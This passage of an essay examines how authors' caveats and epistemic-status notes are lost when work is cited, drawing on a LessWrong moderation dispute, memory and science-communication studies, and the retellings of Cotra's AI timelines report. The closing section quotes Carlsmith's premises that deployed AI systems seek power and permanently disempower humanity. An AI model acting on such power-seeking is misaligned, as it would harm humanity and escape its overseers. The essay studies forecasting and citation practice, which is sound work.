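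Said Achmiz answered that its benefits weren't obvious from the description, that there were no clear public examples of anyone using it, and that nobody whose opinion Achmiz respected had endorsed it. Achmiz added that it came from CFAR, an organisation that runs rationality workshops, "which is an anti-endorsement". Users voted the comment down to −17. A moderator wrote that commenters had an obligation to be "prosocial", and that a simple "I think that..." or "...for me" would have helped a great deal.

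habryka eventually banned Achmiz from the site for three years. In the argument that followed, someone suggested that Achmiz would have cooperated with authors who marked their posts as unfinished and asked for help instead of criticism. habryka looked up the first post on which Achmiz had received a warning and found Raemon's note in the first line. As far as habryka could tell, it had made no difference to how Achmiz behaved, though habryka accepted that it didn't ask people not to criticise. Achmiz replied that Raemon had asked a question and the comment had answered it, exactly as a discussion prompt invites people to do.

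Achmiz has the stronger argument here, because Raemon asked for discussion in the note and put no limits on it. A reader could still take "thinking out loud" as a request to be gentle. Raemon's proposed "Exploratory" label would have been clearer, since it included an instruction for critics to join in the playful spirit.

Achmiz also complained that the moderators had overlooked the markers in the comment itself, such as "my take" and "seems like". They had also overlooked "for me", which appears in the sentence after the remark about CFAR. Both the moderator and CFAR's curriculum director quoted the remark without that sentence. The remark was blunt enough to annoy people anyway, but this is a documented case of a marker being lost in quotation, even though the original was on the same page.

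### Checking people's memories

The thread and the dispute both rely heavily on what people remember. Before the ban at the center of the dispute, habryka named several authors whom Achmiz had discouraged from using LessWrong, including Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. A friend of Achmiz checked both cases in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, a long reply from 2026.

Alexander told the friend that they had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience. habryka answered that Achmiz's name had come up when the two talked around 2019, and that Alexander had probably forgotten. Alexander still didn't remember, but trusted habryka's account. Falkovich had written in 2018 that a negative impression of Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive". habryka paraphrased this as things having got "a lot better".

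The friend is hardly neutral, and the reply also quotes authors who did complain about Achmiz, so habryka may be right about the general problem. But habryka and Alexander are not independent sources on what Alexander thought, because both accounts rely on the same memory.

We can't check the recollection of the EA Forum commenter who couldn't name any posts. It is still some evidence that notes go missing, because the commenter had evidently read many of the posts and seen people cite them, but it can't show how often this happens. People notice a missing note only if they remember the original, so they overlook many losses. They also have little reason to remember a citation that kept the author's doubts, so the losses they do notice may seem more typical than they are.

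## Experiments on warnings, caveats and status labels

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on epistemic-status notes, but psychologists and communication researchers have tested similar things, including warnings before a text, caveats in health news and the label "preprint" on unreviewed papers. Some of these studies look at what readers take in and remember, and others at whether people who retell a text keep its label.

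### Warnings given in advance

The experiments MichaelA mentioned in the EA Forum thread come from Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*. They are about the continued influence effect, the tendency of information to keep shaping people's reasoning after a correction or retraction. In a well-known example, people read that careless storage of volatile materials in a closet caused a warehouse fire, and later that the closet was empty. They remember the correction but may still blame the volatile materials for the fire's intensity.

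In the first experiment, 125 undergraduates read 14 short statements about a minibus crash. According to the fourth, the passengers were elderly people returning to a nursing home. Four of the five groups later read that the passengers were not elderly. One of these groups first read a general warning that people don't always double-check facts before releasing them. Another first read a specific warning that explained the continued influence effect and gave two examples. A third had no warning, but its correction included a replacement fact, that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party.

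After 15 minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get people out of the minibus. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the passengers being old.

| Group | Average number of such answers (maximum 20) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 4.04 |
| General warning, then correction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning, then correction | 2.12 |
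| Correction with replacement fact | 2.22 |

Students given the specific warning gave about half as many answers that relied on the retracted statement as those given the correction alone. The general warning produced a smaller drop that could have been chance, although it was statistically significant among students who remembered the correction. In a second experiment, the specific warning and the replacement fact together lowered the average to 1.04 such answers per student, but 17 of 42 students still gave at least one. A comparison group that had never read about elderly passengers gave none, so the mistakes came from the retracted statement. It didn't seem to matter whether students believed the correction, though the researchers asked only 17 of them.

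Like the warnings, an epistemic-status note comes before the text, and "thinking out loud" is about as vague as the general warning. Some notes are more precise, but the specific warning explained a common memory error to readers, and none of the notes in Vaintrob's list does that.

A bigger difference is that the warnings prepared students for a later correction, which forum posts rarely contain. In the second experiment, one group read the specific warning but no correction. These students averaged 4.64, compared with 5.06 for students in the first experiment who read neither. The comparison is rough, because the groups took part in separate experiments and the warned students had no particular reason to doubt the passengers' age. Still, it gives little reason to think that a warning alone makes people discount what follows.

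Ecker and his co-authors think warnings help people tag a statement as outdated when the correction arrives, and check their memories more carefully afterwards. Lewandowsky explains on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World that a familiar claim may still come to mind automatically without its tag, and that people then judge it to be true unless they make a deliberate effort to remember more. In the same way, a reader who took an epistemic-status note seriously could later recall the claim without the doubt.

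*A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, a later paper, tested refutations given before and after the misinformation. Both reduced people's reliance on it, but refuting it afterwards generally worked better. This somewhat supports Vaintrob's advice to repeat the doubt in the body of a post, although a refutation is much stronger than an admission of uncertainty.

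### Remembering where a claim came from

The forum argument about source amnesia quotes the abstract of *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984). The full paper distinguishes two errors. In source amnesia, people remember a fact but not that anyone in the experiment told them. In source forgetting, they know the fact came from the experiment but name the wrong person.

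Twenty-four students at the University of Toronto listened to two experimenters read invented facts aloud, for example that Jane Fonda refuses to eat chicken. Half took a memory test 20 minutes later, and the other half took it a week later. The table covers only the facts the students recalled.

| Where students said the fact came from | After 20 minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| The right experimenter | 85% | 58% |
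| The wrong experimenter | 12% | 36% |
| Somewhere else, or a guess | 3% | 6% |

Patients with severe memory disorders gave the last kind of answer 39% of the time, after delays of only seconds or minutes. Healthy students almost never gave it, so source amnesia in the strict sense is a poor explanation for what happens to epistemic-status notes within a week. Source forgetting is a better candidate, because students who waited a week did only slightly better than chance at choosing between two experimenters.

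A forum reader might similarly remember that a claim came from LessWrong but not whether it was in the careful post or the speculative one. The students' task was harder in one respect, because nothing suggested that one experimenter was more reliable than the other. An epistemic-status note does give readers a sign of reliability, but the experiment didn't test whether readers later still remember the claim as speculation.

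In other respects the students' task was easier than that of someone citing a post. The experimenters had told them to remember who said what, and both experimenters were in the room during the test. The delay was also only a week, whereas months or years can pass before someone cites a post. Schacter and colleagues accept that healthy people might show real source amnesia after that long, and point out that it is hard to remember who first told you that George Washington was the first president.

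Forum regulars may do better than these students because they know the authors. Schacter and colleagues describe an experiment by Geiselman and Crawley in which people who knew something about the speakers' personal histories were better at remembering which speaker had read a sentence. Familiarity with the person a fact was about also helped, but the benefit faded. After 20 minutes, the Toronto students named the right experimenter for 91% of the facts they recalled about very famous people and 74% of those about invented people. After a week, the figures were 62% and 58%.

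### Caveats and what readers make of them

*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on whether readers notice caveats in news stories. In the first, 164 people each read nine short stories. Three had no caveat, three ended with a general remark that the scientists wanted more research, and three ended with the same remark plus a specific reason. About half the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, and the others rated how interesting the stories were.

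The general caveats made the researchers seem about 14 points less confident on a scale from 0 to 100, and the specific ones about 19 points. Interest didn't change. Another 99 people found the stories equally easy to understand with and without caveats.

Even an irrelevant detail lowered apparent confidence by about 6 points when the researchers introduced it with the words "One caveat to the findings". One such detail was extra activity in a part of the brain that responds to faces. Apparent confidence didn't fall when they introduced the same detail as an exciting development. Readers apparently responded to the announcement of a caveat as well as to its content, so a joke after the words "Epistemic status" might make an author seem slightly less sure.

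The effect of caveats was weaker in complete press releases, at 0.36 standard deviations, than in the shortened versions, where it was 0.90 for general caveats and 1.18 for specific ones. Many forum posts are much longer than a press release, and an epistemic-status note is usually at the top, whereas the caveats in the shortened versions were the last thing people read before answering. Bott and colleagues didn't test whether people still remembered the caveats later.

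They also asked only how confident the researchers were, not whether readers believed the findings, so they don't test Klein's worry that a show of doubt makes an argument more convincing. A study summarised in SciComm Bites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* is more relevant to that worry. People saw researchers as more objective when they disclosed uncertainty about their own work, but trusted the research less when outside scientists raised the doubts.

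Epistemic-status notes are the first kind of disclosure, so Klein may be right that they make the author look good. The result also suggests that readers could respond differently to "the author calls this speculative" and "this is speculative", even though both convey the doubt.

### Whether journalists keep the caveats

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that tracked caveats from press releases to news stories. Nine British press offices sent the researchers draft releases about health research, and the analysis included 312 of them. For a random selection, the researchers suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. For example, a release linking wine to cancer might say that an observational study can't establish that the wine was responsible. For a second, overlapping random selection,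 they suggested matching the wording of the headline and main claim to the evidence, so that wine "may increase" the risk if the study was observational. They then examined 2,257 news stories based on the releases.

The randomised comparison was inconclusive. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had planned to suggest one and in 10% when they hadn't, a difference that could have been due to chance. The press offices weakened the test by rejecting about four in ten of the suggested statements and by adding some of their own in the comparison group.

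The researchers also sorted the stories by what the releases actually contained. The table gives the results for observational studies, where the separate statement was always a caveat.

| Marker | Stories with it when the release had it | Stories with it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious wording in the headline | 56% | 23% |
| Cautious wording in the main claim | 64% | 34% |
| Separate caveat | 20% | 1% |

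Journalists kept cautious wording in the main claim nearly two-thirds of the time, but kept the separate caveat only one-fifth of the time. Some would have written "may" anyway, as the last column shows, but subtracting that column still leaves a gain of at least 30 percentage points for the cautious wording and 19 for the caveat. This is the closest measured comparison between a marker within a claim and one that stands apart from it.

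The figures in the table are not from a randomised comparison, so releases with caveats may have differed from the others in other ways. But most of the caveats in the news probably came from the releases, since stories rarely included one when the release did not. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), an earlier observational study of 996 releases and 1,250 stories, found that the odds of a caveat in a story were more than nine times as high when the release had one.

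Journalists who work from a press release, like writers of newsletter digests, condense someone else's text for people who mostly won't read the original. The caveats in the trial were ordinary sentences in the body of the release, though, and a writer can more easily overlook a note at the top of a post because it isn't part of the argument. But forum writers know the convention and often use it themselves, so they may keep an author's doubts more often than journalists do.

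Journalists didn't need to drop the caveats to avoid boring people. Adams and colleagues found no sign that caveats reduced the number of press releases that got coverage. In a mock newsroom run by Bott and colleagues, 29 journalism students selected press releases with caveats as newsworthy about as often as those without.

### The label "preprint" in the news

A preprint is a scientific paper posted online before peer review. The label applies to the whole paper, much as an epistemic-status note applies to a whole post, and journalists can repeat it in one word. During the pandemic, many guidelines advised them to include it.

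*Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic* (van Schalkwyk and Dudek, 2022) reports a search of four South African news sites for the first half of 2020, which found 80 articles containing 114 mentions of preprints. In 59% of the mentions, nothing showed that the findings were provisional, and the journalist often just referred to "a study". Another 24% included the word "preprint" or said that the paper had not been peer reviewed, without explaining what that meant. Only 5% clearly stated that the findings were provisional.

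Journalists elsewhere disclosed provisional status more often. Van Schalkwyk and Dudek give comparable figures for news with no sign of that status: about 28% in Brazil and 42.5% in a study of 15 English-language outlets led by Alice Fleerackers. The headline of Medical Xpress' *About half of media stories fail to label 'preprint' COVID-19 research* (2021) gives a slightly higher figure for the English-language study. The exact share depends on what counts as a label, since a phrase like "preliminary findings" suggests doubt without mentioning peer review.

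Fleerackers's team also found that more than 90% of the stories linked to the original study, according to The Journalist's Resource, though some didn't say it was a preprint. Links were therefore more dependable than labels, and readers could learn the paper's status by clicking, as they can with a bare link to a forum post.

Even the South African rate of about 40% for some kind of label is higher than the 20% for separate caveats in the press-release trial. The studies are too different for a precise comparison, but a short, standard label plausibly survives more often than a sentence written for one paper. This favours quanticle's case for a fixed menu of epistemic statuses. But journalists also had professional guidelines about preprints, and people who cite forum posts have no similar guidelines.

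Readers may not understand a label even when it survives citation. Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (*Public understanding of preprints*, 2024) collected 1,702 definitions of "preprint" from American students and members of the general public who had just read a news story about one. About 28% of the students and 10% of the general public gave a definition that was at least partly accurate. Some versions of the story explained the term, which helped the students but not the general public.

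Fleerackers and colleagues also describe an experiment with five groups of people. A brief statement that preprints haven't been peer reviewed didn't change how credible people found the research. They found it less credible only when the statement came with a longer explanation of peer review. "Epistemic status" is probably at least as obscure as "preprint", so a journalist who quotes a forum post would do better to write that the author was guessing than to copy "Epistemic status: exploratory".

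Preprint labels also differ from epistemic-status notes in who decides to use them. The repository arXiv puts a notice on COVID-19 papers warning that they have not been peer reviewed and that the news media shouldn't report them as established without consulting several experts. The notice appears even on *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic* (Alperin, Shores and colleagues, 2024), which is about journalism. Every paper in the category gets the same notice, so it doesn't show how sure the authors are. Writers choose whether to add an epistemic-status note and make it specific to the post, so it gives readers more information, but anyone who repeats it has to read it first.

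The rates from 2020 may not hold now. As the title of the 2024 paper indicates, journalists have become much less likely to use preprints. Fiscutean and Rosu counted words that express scientific uncertainty in news from the beginning of the pandemic and from its declared end. By the end, general-interest publications had returned to their earlier levels, while science publications still used many such words. Specialist bloggers who cite forum posts may be more like the science publications.

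### Retractions and sharing

A retraction is a much stronger label, because it means the authors or the journal have withdrawn the paper. Researchers tracked 3,985 retracted papers online and found that they got more attention after publication than similar unretracted papers, especially from news outlets and knowledge repositories. Much of that attention may have come before the retractions, so it doesn't show that people ignored the notices. Twitter posts also expressed more uncertainty about the retracted papers than about the others, so some people who shared them also passed on doubt. Unlike an epistemic-status note, a retraction comes after publication, so earlier citations can't mention it. Hua's second note was also added after publication.

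Expressions of doubt can also become rarer through selective sharing, even if nobody removes them. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 2 million Twitter messages about scientific findings and found that people shared the more uncertain ones less often. An experiment gave the same result. This seems to conflict with the finding that caveats don't make news stories less interesting, but people may be willing to read something they wouldn't share with their followers.

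Readers on LessWrong may be more willing to share hedged claims, since many of them value hedging and Zuegel got praise for it. On Twitter, though, a post that mentions an author's doubts about a claim will probably spread less than one that omits them, so most readers may see the claim without the doubts.

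## One forecasting report followed through its summaries

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong while working as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The report estimates when someone will build transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

The report is useful to follow because Cotra marked it heavily and several well-known writers then retold it for different readers. GreaterWrong's copy of the post lists about 190 later posts and comments that link to it, including many duplicates, with the most recent from May 2026. The retellings below are among the best known. Their writers knew the subject, and some knew Cotra, so fewer of the markers may have survived in other retellings.

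### The method and its markers

Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using six comparisons with biology called anchors. Three of them assume a model that uses about as much computation as a human brain, and differ in how long each practice task lasts, from about a second to about 32 years. The others start from the information in the human genome, the computation a brain does in one lifetime, and the computation all animal brains did during evolution. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, from 5% for the lifetime anchor to 30% for practice tasks of medium length, and left 10% for the chance that none of them would work. In the forecast, the computation needed falls each year as algorithms improve, while the computation a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper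 and budgets grow. The probability that a developer can afford enough reaches 50% in 2052. Cotra guessed that the reasons to expect transformative AI later than this roughly cancelled out the reasons to expect it earlier, and rounded the median to 2050.

These are the main markers in the post and the report:

- The title calls it a draft. Cotra had written most of it before July and hadn't fully taken in the feedback since then.
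- The estimates were "very much in flux", many of the inputs weren't well pinned down, and there might be errors.
- The conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".
- Cotra asked people not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting only the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter.
- The results are a probability distribution over years. Cotra also gave a range of plausible medians, from 2040 to 2080.
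- In the section on algorithmic progress, Cotra admitted to having done "very little research" on the subject and to having spent less time on it than on any of the other three main components.

The request about sharing is partly a marker of doubt, since Cotra justified it by citing possible errors and the missing institutional view. Another reason, which Cotra gave to one reader, was that some people working to reduce AI risk had worried that wide circulation would encourage others to make AI more capable. Cotra wasn't convinced but respected their judgment.

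### Shah's summary

The EA Forum's cross-post of December 2020 kept the whole introductory note, as cross-posts usually do. The summaries had to leave things out.

Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, devoted an entire issue to the report, *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors* (2020). Shah first posted the text as a comment under Cotra's post. In the comment, Shah replaced the graphs with a note explaining that they were in flux and easy to share in a low-bandwidth way. The newsletter also has a note that the report was still a draft and that its numbers might have changed since Shah read it.

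Shah also kept the distinction between being able to afford the training and having transformative AI. The summary gives 2052 for the first and 2050 for the second, with three reasons the AI might arrive later and three reasons it might arrive earlier. It also includes the range of plausible medians.

But the graphs also showed readers the distribution. Without them, Shah's summary gives no probability for any year except the medians. "A median of 2052", which Shah put in bold, is at least as easy to share as a graph but less informative. A sentence giving the chance by 2036 and by 2100 would have restored some of that information.

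Shah partly conveyed the note about algorithmic progress, writing that everything except the computation needed for training was "estimated relatively quickly without too much detail". This covers algorithms, chip prices and spending, so readers couldn't tell that Cotra had worked least on algorithms. Shah also thought most of the uncertainty would come from the amount of computation needed, so someone looking for the weakest part of the forecast would wrongly have started there instead of with algorithms. They could still have questioned the figure for algorithms, because Shah reported it along with Cotra's reason for it.

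Shah then changed a few of the inputs and got a personal median of about 2055. Karnofsky, who wrote the next summary, later gave a 50% chance by 2060 and said this was largely based on Cotra's analysis. Someone who lists 2050, 2055 and 2060 as three forecasts is therefore mostly counting one model three times, much like the people in Vaintrob's example who all rely on A.

### Karnofsky's short version

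Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarized the report for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He reproduced the report's main chart and gave three points from the distribution: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Cotra's request was about people posting graphics by themselves, so Karnofsky's reproduction of the chart, which came with several thousand words of explanation, doesn't seem to breach it. He was also in a good position to know whether the request still applied. He did simplify the chart, telling readers that they could roughly read it as the probability of transformative AI by a given year, with "some additional nuance" in the report.

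Karnofsky left out the word "draft" in this version and gave his own warnings instead. He called the framework complex and fairly new, and wrote that people shouldn't consider its forecasts highly reliable. These warnings are at least as strong as "draft", and a general reader would probably understand them better. "Draft" also suggests that a corrected version will follow. Cotra was still calling it "my draft report" in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

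Karnofsky listed six very uncertain parts of the method. One was how to estimate future advances in hardware and software. These include algorithmic progress, but he didn't mention how little research Cotra had done on it. He singled out the estimate of how costly it is for a model to practise the hardest tasks, because technical reviewers had found that part the most contentious.

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares his figures with the reports behind them. It gives Cotra's best guesses as 18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, and concludes that Karnofsky's figures agree with them after rounding. Leaving out the range around each figure lost more information than rounding did. For 2036, Cotra's conservative estimate was 2% and her aggressive estimate was 45%. "More than 10%" is true of her best guess but doesn't show how wide that range was.

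In a footnote, Karnofsky nearly reversed the disclaimer about the institutional view. To disclose a conflict of interest, he wrote that the report was "an Open Philanthropy analysis" and that he helped run the organisation. This was accurate, since Cotra worked there, but a reader who saw only the footnote would probably assume that Open Philanthropy endorsed the conclusions.

People still argue about what Open Philanthropy believed. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* sets out the view that the organisation and effective altruists generally had bad timelines, and that these beliefs controlled funding. One reply defends Cotra's 2050 median against Yudkowsky's forecasts. Cotra's disclaimer doesn't settle the argument, because it included the word "yet", and a year later Karnofsky wrote that his own best guesses were similar to the report's. By then, it was fair to say that one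 of the organisation's leaders broadly agreed with Cotra, though this still didn't make her view an official position.

### Bounding or pinpointing

Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined conversations. In one, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicts in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010, based on the computing power of the brain. Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He argues that Moravec can extrapolate only the first, and that ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the prediction.

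The dialogue represents Cotra's report with a character called "OpenPhil", and so omits the disclaimer that the report does not state the institution's view. Yudkowsky did keep the uncertainty. Asked whether the report puts AI about 30 years away, "with however many caveats", the character gives the median as 2050 and adds that there are "very wide credible intervals around both sides". Yudkowsky then cites Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away.

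Reporting Cotra's doubt accurately makes no difference to Yudkowsky's argument. He expected the first successful AI to use a method that Cotra's inputs didn't apply to. If he was right, wide intervals wouldn't help much, because the calculation would be about the wrong method.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky objected that the report doesn't assume developers will use current methods. About half of the reply is quotations, because Karnofsky had often been surprised by how critics mischaracterised the work they criticised. Cotra had written that the model was "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI". It estimated whether developers could afford one particular route, and someone might succeed by a cheaper route before they could. Cotra expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years, because data or testing might hold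 developers back, and too low for the distant future, because people would probably have found other routes by then.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky used Cotra's model to set rough limits, which he called bounding. He contrasted it with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on the temperature. He knew that Cotra's model left out important influences on AI, but still used it to judge which probabilities were reasonable.

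| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Yudkowsky answered this too, arguing that an upper limit is valid only if the expensive route would work. He suspected that scaling up the existing design would stop producing much improvement not far beyond GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the existing design would probably work, given decades of further innovation.

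Not all the quotations in Karnofsky's reply support his position. In one, Cotra calls the most reasonable reading of the results "a rough central estimate for when TAI will be developed", where TAI is transformative AI, which is closer to pinpointing a date than to bounding it. Karnofsky explained that Cotra saw the median as structurally likely to be too late, but had also adjusted for considerations on the other side. Yudkowsky therefore had good grounds for treating 2050 as Cotra's central guess, though Karnofsky was also justified in saying that the report allowed for other routes. A summary that includes only one of these passages makes either Yudkowsky or Karnofsky look careless.

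People can also use the model without relying on its median. A reviewer whose comment appears on the GreaterWrong copy called the report the best thing ever written about AI timelines, and wanted everyone to start from its framework and put in their own numbers. The reviewer thought that the computation needed was lower than Cotra estimated and might fall faster. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that many people would build their own version, and thought most were only looking at the default median. The retellings support the second commenter, since all of them give a median and few explain how to change it.

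### Alexander's essay and the shorter retellings

Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) brought the dispute to the readers of his blog. He acknowledged drawing on both Karnofsky's article and Shah's comment, so the essay is partly a summary of summaries. Its figures of 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100 are consistent with the earlier versions.

He also passed on the report's description of itself as "informal", but joked that some people might consider a 169-page report likely to affect millions of dollars in funding fairly formal. A long report full of equations looks thoroughly researched, and readers may trust that impression more than the author's warning. Klein similarly worried about how readers respond to a number at the top of an essay.

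Elsewhere, Alexander summarized the report in one sentence, which an index of his blog reproduces on its page *Ajeya Cotra*. By his account, Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. He linked to the report and added that others, such as Yudkowsky, thought it might happen sooner. Two probabilities and a mention of disagreement are quite a lot for one sentence, but he didn't indicate there that the report was a draft or that the model was about affordability.

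Epoch AI's visual guide, *Grokking bioanchors*, conveys the report's status better, calling it a draft in the first line. Readers can click on boxes in the diagrams to open the relevant part of the original, which is especially useful for section-level notes because readers can see them where the author wrote them. Cotra gave detailed feedback on the guide.

When Cotra's median moved to 2040 in 2022, the person who announced the change on the EA Forum deleted "median" from the title so that "2040" and the link icon would fit on one line of the front page. A commenter asked for the word to be restored, in case readers got the impression that Cotra thought "we're ok until 2040". The body of the post did include the word.

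Automatically written abstracts introduced new errors. The abstract for Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), correctly gives 2052 as the median date for affordability, but adds "a range from 2036 to 2100". That range leaves out 38% of the probability, 18% before 2036 and 20% after 2100. The abstract for Shah's newsletter mentions "aligned, unaligned, and neutral views", which do not appear in Shah's summary.

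The table compares the main retellings.

| Retelling | Dates and probabilities | Other markers kept | Lost or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Forum cross-post | In the linked report | The whole introductory note | Nothing from the note |
| Shah | Medians of 2052 and 2050; plausible medians from 2040 to 2080 | Draft status, numbers in flux, sharing request, affordability | Probabilities for other years; institutional-view disclaimer; algorithms no longer the least-studied part |
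| Karnofsky's short version | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, about 80% by 2100 | New warnings about reliability | Draft status; "an Open Philanthropy analysis"; algorithms no longer the least-studied part |
| Yudkowsky | Median of 2050 with very wide intervals | A key assumption might fail | Report presented as the voice of "OpenPhil" |
| Karnofsky's reply | Median of 2050, in a quotation from Yudkowsky | Cotra's own words on what the model leaves out | More weight on bounding than on Cotra's "central estimate" |
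| Alexander's essay | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 | "Informal" | Joke at the expense of "informal" |
| Alexander's sentence | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 | Disagreement from others | Draft status, affordability, algorithms |

The medians run from 2050 to 2055, a small difference compared with Cotra's own range of 2040 to 2080. Numbers were the easiest thing to pass on, but none of the retellings in the table mentions that algorithmic progress was the part Cotra had studied least.

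### The component Cotra had studied least

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then he considered a date in the 2050s implausible, and put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. He thought Cotra had been right about a great deal, including the importance of computing power and roughly how much companies would spend on it. The biggest mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

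Alexander quoted in full Cotra's note on algorithmic progress, which includes grounds and a level of confidence as well as the admission about effort. Cotra's main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much less computation it took by 2019 to match an image classifier from 2012. Cotra knew of one other paper that tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, but hadn't examined it in detail and used a colleague's impression of its results. Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, because researchers can't directly optimise the training of a transformative model before anyone has built one. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and predicted that many readers would want to change it.

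Converting the estimates to the same units shows how far off they were.

| Estimate | Time to halve the computation needed | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 68% |
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3 years | 26% to 41% |
| Later data, as Alexander reports them | About 7.5 months | 200% |

The adjustment made the forecast worse, but the paper's own figure would also have been much too low. Alexander explains that progress looks slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and that matching the old image classifier was one of these tasks.

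Small differences in a yearly rate soon become large. In five years, algorithms become about 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

Alexander's comparison comes from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold each year. It grew 10.7-fold, about three times as fast. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 in that difference and everything else for a factor of about 1.3, so it is fair to say that algorithms, the neglected component, did "most of the damage". When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

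By contrast, the length of the practice tasks, which reviewers had found contentious, made little difference to the result. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

Even the full probability distribution was a poor substitute for the note, because someone who copied the entire graph correctly would still have made the forecast look more certain than Cotra's own words did. The distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in chip prices rather than ranges. Cotra expressed doubt about algorithms in the text, but the probabilities reflected very little of it.

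The blogger Nostalgebraist, an early critic, did quote the note while arguing that the whole model depended on Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power. Nostalgebraist praised Cotra's openness and complained only that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Alexander thinks the criticism was right in spirit, though Nostalgebraist brought up algorithms "almost as an aside" and made Moore's Law the main target.

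Readers in 2020 could have seen which marker mattered, though it is easier to see now that the outcome is known. Cotra had said which of the four components had received the least attention, and anyone who knew that this component was a yearly growth rate could work out that a mistake in it would compound.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) disputes Alexander's explanation and attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation an AI model does while it answers. On this account, Yudkowsky was right that something outside Cotra's model would make its forecast wrong. Alexander thinks test-time compute is important but probably has too small an effect to explain the error. A commenter on the reply partly agrees with him, because the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people. If the reply is right, summaries that repeated Cotra's note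 would have warned readers about only part of the problem.

Another commenter there thought it was a mistake to publish an estimate "with that many caveats". In 2015, this person had to estimate the future market for carbon-fibre car parts and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers differing more than a thousandfold. They explained this in the introduction and left out the number. Leaving out Cotra's median would have prevented people from repeating it without its markers, but it would also have made it harder for Crox to find out which assumption was wrong.

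A citation could have included both the median and the most important doubt about it in one sentence: "Cotra's draft report gives a median of 2050, assuming that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, a rate Cotra had researched very little."

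## Two sets of explicit probabilities and how they were repeated

Joe Carlsmith and Paul Christiano published single percentages, which are easier to repeat than the probability distribution Cotra's summarisers had to condense. Both told readers not to put much weight on their percentages, which then appeared in forum summaries, news headlines and lists such as Wikipedia's table of P(doom) values. P(doom) is a person's credence that AI leads to existential catastrophe, though people often use the term without saying what counts as doom or by when.

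### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. An existential catastrophe here is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. Carlsmith, who like Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises, gave each a credence assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the credences.

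| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build and afford AI that beats the best humans at important tasks, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
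| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

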